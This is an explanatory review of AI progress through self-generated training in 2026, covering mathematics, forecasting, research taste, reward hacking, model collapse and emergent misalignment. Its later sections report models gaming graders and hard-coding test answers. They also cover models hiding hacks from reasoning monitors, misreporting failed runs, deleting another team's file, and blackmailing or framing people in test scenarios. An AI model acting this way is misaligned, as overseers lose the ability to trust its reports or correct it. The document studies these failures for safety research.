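In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. By early December, AI had helped resolve many more famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

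Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind of answer to check. The model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result.

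A long proof requires many decisions that nobody grades one by one, such as which approach to try and when to give it up. Some of the solutions drew on distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". So a model rewarded for finished proofs can apparently also show good judgement about how to reach them, at least when the goal is fixed.

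Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics when a checker can separate good proofs from bad ones. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved roughly 6 percent of them, which is a very good result under that condition. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with complete proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. An adviser who was right 6 percent of the time would be useless unless someone else could pick out the right advice.

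The model did not have to decide which questions were worth asking, either. People sometimes also make some of the judgements within a proof. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of unsolved problems for testing models, declined to credit AI with one solution because human collaborators had made some of the most important mathematical decisions.

Progress is uneven even among subjects that programs can grade. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark scores, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

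### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. People graded the output by the standard they would apply to an employee, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent in the October round. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

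The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. The code had run at every step, and a test suite would probably have passed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for having models grade themselves on such tasks.

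GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in that round and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so skill at gradable tasks evidently doesn't determine how well a model does on other tasks. The previous Claude model had scored 65 percent a few weeks earlier, so performance on this kind of work can apparently improve quickly.

Choosing a research direction can be hard for a model even when the result is easy to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The lack of a verifier can't explain this, because the models could measure each idea by trying it. The comparison used only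 one human paper, though, and developers probably remember their best ideas better than the many that failed.

### Forecasting and late answers

Forecasts are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than essays. No checker can grade a forecast when it is made, but it can be graded once the outcome is known.

Even then, a single answer is weak evidence of how good the judgement was. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent averages 0.21 and a forecast of 60 percent averages 0.22. The better forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 such questions, and a model that learned only from new events would have to wait for all of them to be resolved.

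The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of bots against a team of professionals. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
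| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion using different questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions in such contests are short-term. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May. A bot that predicts the next few months well may not be able to predict which research programme will produce useful results in ten years.

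Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a scaffold, a program that leads it through research with prompts and tools. Metaculus surveyed the developers in an earlier tournament and concluded that scaffolds matter much more once everyone uses frontier models. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

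### Whether judgement is catching up

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One test compares models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another test measures how much computing a model's experiments need to reach a given result, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best OpenAI model completed none in March and about 16 percent in November.

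These results are strong evidence against the view that models improve only at mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence that skill spreads by itself, because each test turns judgement into something a developer can grade. Once experts have rated an argument, developers can use the rating as a reference answer and train models directly on similar ratings. Todd thinks that skills carry over from checkable tasks, but also says that the standard methods work on harder-to-check tasks and only take longer. If so, developers could make AI general without much transfer by finding ways to grade one kind of work after another. People would then have to build each new grader, so the third claim would fail even though the fourth had seemed to hold.

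None of the 2026 results on mathematics, office work, forecasting or judgement isolates the effect of self-generated exploration. Frontier models also learn from human text, human preferences and tasks that experts write. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, had solved an 80-year-old puzzle. That rules out a special final stage of training, but the model may still have practised a lot of mathematics earlier. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of its 372 results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

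### Whether taste requires choosing one's own projects

Taste, in research or writing, is the ability to judge whether a long and uncertain project is worth pursuing. The usual explanation for AI's slow progress at taste is that nobody can write a verifier for it. A rival explanation starts from the fact that people acquire taste from feedback that is late, partial and often wrong. They develop their own sense of how their work is going, and outside feedback only has to keep that sense roughly accurate.

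On this view, models lack control over their own training. Reward training strengthens the choices a model made in its successful attempts, so if people pick the question and design the experiment, the model practises only carrying out their plans. Pretraining gives it even less control, because nothing it does affects what it reads next. Pretraining is also said to commit most of the network to predicting text, a structure that later training can refine but not easily replace. A model with real taste would therefore have to choose its own projects from very early on.

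Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens is an analogy. One kitten walked around a chamber, and its movements carried a second kitten in a small gondola so that both saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to reach out its paws normally when someone lowered it towards a surface.

The premise about poor feedback is partly right, because Wilson, Huang and Huang found that random labelling mistakes do little harm, while systematic ones can push training in the wrong direction. Human judgements of essays and research plans probably contain many systematic mistakes, since polish, confidence or fashion can sway reviewers. Biased feedback may be a bigger problem than late feedback.

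The premise about control is correct for GRPO in the narrow sense that a model can't earn reward for a choice it never makes. But a model can also learn choices in other ways, such as by imitation. DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter model did much better when it imitated a stronger model's reasoning than when it explored on its own, whereas in SPIRAL self-play beat imitation. Neither experiment involved choosing a project, so neither shows what taste requires.

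Control over its own projects is not enough for a learner. Bailey and colleagues' proposer chose its own theorems, but without the Guide's scores it ended up writing long, pointless ones. The learner also needs some sign of which projects were worth picking, so control doesn't remove the verifier problem as easily as the argument implies.

The claim about pretraining is the weakest. It relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task on its own. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the rest of the network becomes useless for later learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that models developed methods during reward training that they had not used before, although they needed the right pieces from pretraining.

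A version of the kitten experiment would test the central premise directly. One copy of a model would choose and carry out a long series of small research projects. A second copy would carry out the same projects without choosing them, and both would train on the results. Each copy would then choose new projects in an unfamiliar field, and a third model would carry out all of them so that differences in execution didn't affect the comparison. If experts who didn't know which copy had chosen each project found the first copy's projects more valuable, choosing would have taught it something that execution alone did not.

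## Reward hacking

The fifth claim is that the process can run for many rounds without stalling or going wrong. One way it can go wrong is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes it as exploiting flaws in how work is graded. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which earns as much reward as solving the problem.

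Bailey and colleagues' proposer hacked its reward by writing bloated theorems, Shafayat and colleagues' model by giving the same answer to every problem, and a Darwin Gödel Machine agent by deleting the markers used to catch false claims.

An error is not reward hacking just because it earns reward. If a checker misses a slip in a model's calculation, the slip becomes a hack only if the model learns to repeat it because it earns reward. An unexpected solution is not a hack if it does what people wanted. AlphaEvolve's matrix method surprised experts, but it multiplies matrices correctly. A good test is whether the person who set the task would still accept the result after learning how the model got it. Drift differs from hacking because no reward favours it. SIMA 2 got worse at science questions during its game training, but the decline earned it no reward.

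### How exploration finds a checker's mistakes

Suppose a model truly solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about 91 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong. In general,

wrong share of rewarded attempts = (1 − p)f ÷ [p + (1 − p)f]

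where p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

| Chance that an attempt is right | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A checker that does almost no harm on problems the model solves half the time can still reward more wrong answers than right ones on the hardest problems, where exploration can help most.

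Making more attempts does not raise the share of accepted answers that are right. With a perfect checker, 1,000 attempts at the problem above would have a 63 percent chance of finding a right answer. With the 1 percent error rate, a randomly chosen accepted answer is still right only about 9 percent of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which a small number of attempts works almost as well as it would with a perfect checker, but performance stops improving as the number grows.

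Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern when they had experts re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28 percent of these solutions wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get one accepted, 35 percent where the model needed three or four, and 49 percent where it needed five to eight. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had reported a similar rise for programs checked by unit tests. The model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

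More attempts can also uncover flaws that one attempt would miss. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an automated attacker that searched for incorrect patches able to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with one attempt each, and on 28.5 percent when it could keep trying.

Training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Under GRPO, if the checker accepts only one attempt in a group of 16, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, whether it is right or wrong. GRPO therefore reinforces a wrong attempt accepted by mistake as strongly as a rare discovery.

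If the calculation is right, easier training problems should reduce hacking, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that they do. Models trained on easier coding problems were slower to start hacking and hacked less in the end. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps made no significant difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

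### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Training can still work when most rewarded attempts are wrong, provided the checker's mistakes are random. In the example above, a right attempt always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it only 1 percent of the time, so on average training still favours right answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker's quality as

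J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In the analysis, random mistakes mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. The model learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero. Tests on programming tasks confirmed the change at zero.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, even though J was still 0.4. The formula therefore leaves out something that differs between models.

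A checker's mistake is exploitable if it depends on something the policy can learn to produce. Suppose the wrong answers that the checker accepts all use the same trick, and the trick always earns full reward, as real solutions do. The trick appears in about 1 percent of attempts and real solutions in 0.1 percent. If training made both more common by the same factor until they crowded out everything else, the model would use the trick 91 percent of the time. Training could then no longer correct the problem, as with vote rewards.

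Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another experiment, a language model judged the answers, and 94 percent of them became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

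### How often models hack

Training can reinforce a hack only if it appears in the model's samples, just as with good answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight small open models on number puzzles with a test they could tamper with, and only two learned to exploit it. The researchers then repeated the experiment after first training the models to imitate examples that included the hack. The models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent in two of them during training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model never learned to hack.

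Models can also discover a hack during a long session, without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden method, but after using it once they were much more likely to use it again.

Reward hacking rates for finished frontier models vary widely with the model and the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from zero for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

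*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's 25 test scenarios cover more than fooling a grader. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a very capable model doesn't have to hack often in such tests, but it doesn't show how often the model hacked during training.

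Companies keep their training recipes private, which makes it impossible for outsiders to separate the effect of reward training from everything else by studying finished models, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. Earlier work on OpenAI's o3, cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), provides some indirect evidence from inside one company's training. It found that the model reasoned about its grader more and more as reinforcement learning continued. Reasoning about a grader is not the same as cheating it, but it puts a model in a better position to find the grader's flaws.

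### When training penalises written reasoning

Models often state in their written reasoning that they intend to take a shortcut, so developers can look for hacks by reading it. A training run at Google shows why penalising a model for writing such things can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during that run.

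Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the model's text rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Language associated with hacking became 61 percent less common, so anyone who relied on that language would have concluded that the problem was going away.

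If those signs rose in proportion to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacks were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

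OpenAI researchers had reported much the same result in the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*. As Vaid recounts, they based part of the training reward on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A hack can spread without training if agents see one another's work. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

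In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a notice that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
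| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The contrast between 94 and 4 percent may exaggerate the effect, because the teams wrote their own records and some problems may have been more tempting to cheat on than others. A controlled version, in which Vaid decided what the record contained, is more reliable. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for the same model, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

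Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. When lone agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such notice. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed them a working method without suggesting that cheating was allowed.

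Some of the effect carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 against 32 percent.

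Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater whose work six neighbours could see. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem.

Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, most began with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Still, the setup resembles systems such as AlphaEvolve, which show a model earlier programs and their scores. A cheat saved in such a system's archive could influence many later attempts. If developers then trained the model on the accepted work, the cheat could also become part of its parameters, though Vaid leaves open whether this would have lasting effects.

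### Remedies and their limits

A stricter checker reduces the share of wrong answers that earn reward. Hidden tests are especially useful because a policy can't hard-code answers to inputs it hasn't seen. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes them. But stricter tests can reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi cite research in which 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps in existing tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A proof checker almost eliminates false proofs, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

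Combining checks works well if their mistakes are independent. In the example with one right answer in 1,000, requiring two independent checks that each accept 1 percent of wrong answers would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 91 to 9 percent. If the second check accepted half of the wrong answers that passed the first, the share would still be 83 percent. Language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Asking one judge repeatedly is no better, because repeated agreement doesn't show that a learned judge is sound (*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, 2026).

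Developers can undo tampering with test files by restoring the originals before grading, as Wei and colleagues did in their self-play with software bugs. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up hacking 99.9 percent of the time and solving only 1.2 percent of problems. Restoring the files doesn't prevent the cheating Vaid studied, in which the submitted program contained the expected answers.

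People can also audit a sample of the rewarded attempts. Rao and colleagues' experts caught many errors that AI judges missed. They judged 49 percent of accepted solutions to the hardest problems wrong, while the two AI judges put the figure at 24 and 13 percent. Audits are most likely to catch hacks that are already common. If a new hack accounts for one in 1,000 rewarded attempts, an audit of 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require auditing about 3,000. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers doubted that manual checking could keep up as models' work grew more complex.

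Leaving a model's written reasoning out of the reward helps keep that reasoning useful for finding hacks, but doesn't guarantee that it is honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that hacked consistently during reinforcement learning. When the training included the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the models learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem. Vaid also cites work in which models learned to conceal hacks when training penalised only their final actions, and then concealed them on new tasks too. Developers therefore need to check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

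## Drift over repeated rounds of self-training

A model that never hacks its reward can still drift as it trains on its own outputs for many rounds. It may lose variety because it stops producing rare but useful answers. Errors may also accumulate, since each version copies the previous version's mistakes and adds its own. Researchers usually call these two problems model collapse. The model's values and safety behaviour can also drift, for example when practice at programming makes it more willing to deceive people.

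### How resampling loses variety

Suppose a model is trained on ten solutions to the same type of problem, nine using method A and one using method B, and both methods work. The model learns these proportions exactly and writes ten new solutions, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them uses B is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, in which case B is absent from all later training data. Otherwise, B's share varies randomly from round to round until all the solutions use the same method. Across all runs, that method is B 10 percent of the time.

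One way to measure variety is the chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different methods. If each model writes n solutions,

average variety after t rounds = starting variety × (1 − 1/n)^t

With ten solutions per round, half the variety is gone after about seven rounds, while with 1,000 it takes about 700. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the same result for language models. A model trained only on its own samples ends up producing a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

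The best-known early study is by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they found indiscriminate training on generated content made rare events disappear and narrowed the model's behaviour, and that they called the damage irreversible.

A common reply is that developers can keep the old data. In the example, they could add each new batch to a pool that still contains the ten original solutions. The first new batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so each batch changes the pool less than the one before. The pool loses an average of 2.5 percent of its variety in the first round, 1.1 percent in the second and 0.6 percent in the third.

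| Rounds | Variety left if new data replace old | Variety left if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 94% |

If all data is kept, the average loss of variety never exceeds about 6 percent, however long the process runs, even though the original solutions make up only 2 percent of the pool by round 50.

### Errors that point the same way

Keeping old data works less well against errors that always push the model in the same direction. Xie and Hu list three sources of error in repeated training: samples are finite, the model may not be able to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best parameters. The first eliminates method B. The other two can push every version of the model in the same direction.

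Suppose a model's length estimates are on average 1 cm longer than those in its training data, which were initially correct. If each round's estimates replace the previous training data, the data will overstate lengths by an average of 50 cm after 50 rounds. If all the data stay in the pool, the average error is about 3.5 cm, but it keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that replacing and accumulating data can lead to very different results, and that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

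### Filtering with a verifier

Self-generated exploration also differs from the basic collapse experiments because a verifier selects the outputs the model learns from. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. Without filtering, the images degraded badly and lost their variety. When a verifier rejected poor images, it added information that the original 500 lacked, and the digits grew sharper until they looked comparable to those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

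But a verifier's bias determines where the process ends. Yi and colleagues prove this for a linear model with a verifier that accepts any answer close enough to its own estimate. Over many rounds, the model converges on that estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges, but not what it converges on. In the length example, a verifier whose estimate was 2 cm too long would stop the error at about 2 cm instead of 50 cm. It would also pull an accurate model 2 cm off, so early gains can level off or reverse.

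A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it has no estimate of its own to pull the model towards. It can keep false proofs out of the training data for any number of rounds, but it does nothing to preserve variety, since methods A and B both pass. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward maximised the average reward but eventually eliminated diversity.

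Reward training can reduce variety even without unlucky samples. Suppose a model uses correct methods A and B in 60 and 10 percent of attempts, and a wrong method in the other 30 percent. Each success earns the same reward, but A produces six times as many successes as B. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per method, GRPO therefore raises A's number six times as much as B's, and A's lead grows. This may help explain why coverage sometimes narrowed after reward training, and why Bailey and colleagues' solver came to make nearly identical attempts.

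### How much human data is enough

As of 2026, researchers disagree about how much fresh human data a model needs to avoid collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share is not enough. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the outputs of diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, stayed stable when 90 percent of each round's data were fresh.

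Some of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Many papers describe it as a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines it as an error significantly larger than training on the same amount of natural data would have produced. Under that definition, a model can collapse while still improving, if natural data would have improved it much more.

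These results also rest on the assumption that the goal is to reproduce an existing distribution, such as human writing. Self-generated exploration is partly meant to find answers that people have not written, so moving away from human text is not necessarily a failure. There is also no equal amount of natural data to compare the self-generated data with. The collapse results are most relevant to the variety of a model's attempts and to subjects with weak checkers, and least relevant to whether its formal proofs are correct.

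Xie and Hu list early signs of drift that developers can watch for: falling entropy, rising probability for tokens that were already common, and worse performance on rare cases. Because lost variety is hard to recover from the model itself, developers need to keep earlier versions and their data so they can revert.

### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

A model's values can change while its answers stay varied and its programs keep passing their tests, so none of these signs would reveal the change. The best-known example comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training whose graders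 could be exploited.

The models learned to cheat on programming tests, which is reward hacking, and they also began to behave worse in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that they pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. It was a form of drift, because the coding tests did not reward it.

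MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the spread by adding an instruction during training that described reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Cheating probably strengthens a general tendency to behave badly only when it goes against instructions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the hacking itself and using more varied safety training also worked.

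Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. They then scored the models on a wide range of simulated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it, and in the other, it could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. With an inoculation prompt, scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated.

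They also tested whether developers could protect a model in advance, without controlling its later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Its answers then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents.

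| Preparation before learning to cheat | Misalignment score across runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Synthetic documents approving of reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Synthetic documents did work when they created a new association. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these and then taught to cheat gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a link but do not easily override one that pretraining has already established, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. They used very little text compared with pretraining and tested only one model and one set of tasks.

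The model's approving answers did not predict how the next stage of training would change its behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who checks for drift by asking a model about its values between rounds.

### How general the effect is

Some models learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that broad misalignment appeared only in some models and some runs. Jose and Stastny add that the institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, whereas they and Anthropic did.

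A good score after a remedy may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in contexts that trigger it. A test that doesn't include those contexts would miss it.

These experiments are also much shorter than the loops that would lead to general AI. Jose and Stastny's usual run had 24 training steps. In the models trained on approving documents, misalignment levelled off once they cheated successfully on nearly every attempt, which left GRPO with little training signal. A system that kept finding new tasks with new flaws would keep learning, and nobody knows whether its misalignment would level off too.

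In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works, developers could look for what caused a model's values to change, instead of only testing whether they changed.

### Drift in agents that teach themselves

Zhao and colleagues may have seen this third kind of drift in self-play. While training Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, they occasionally found worrying passages in its reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". They give only one example, which is enough to justify looking for more but doesn't establish how often this happens or whether self-play caused it. Absolute Zero's rewards depend on answers and formatting, so they don't discourage such reasoning.

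An agent can also drift without any change to its parameters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through their own experience, and introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks. Others introduced security flaws when they built and reused tools, and a flawed tool can affect every later task that uses it. These problems appeared even in agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

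### Whether good behaviour can carry over too

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, the right training might do the same for good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

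Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. But conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice worked equally well with just 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour.

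In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The most relevant finding for drift is that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but this later stage used tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

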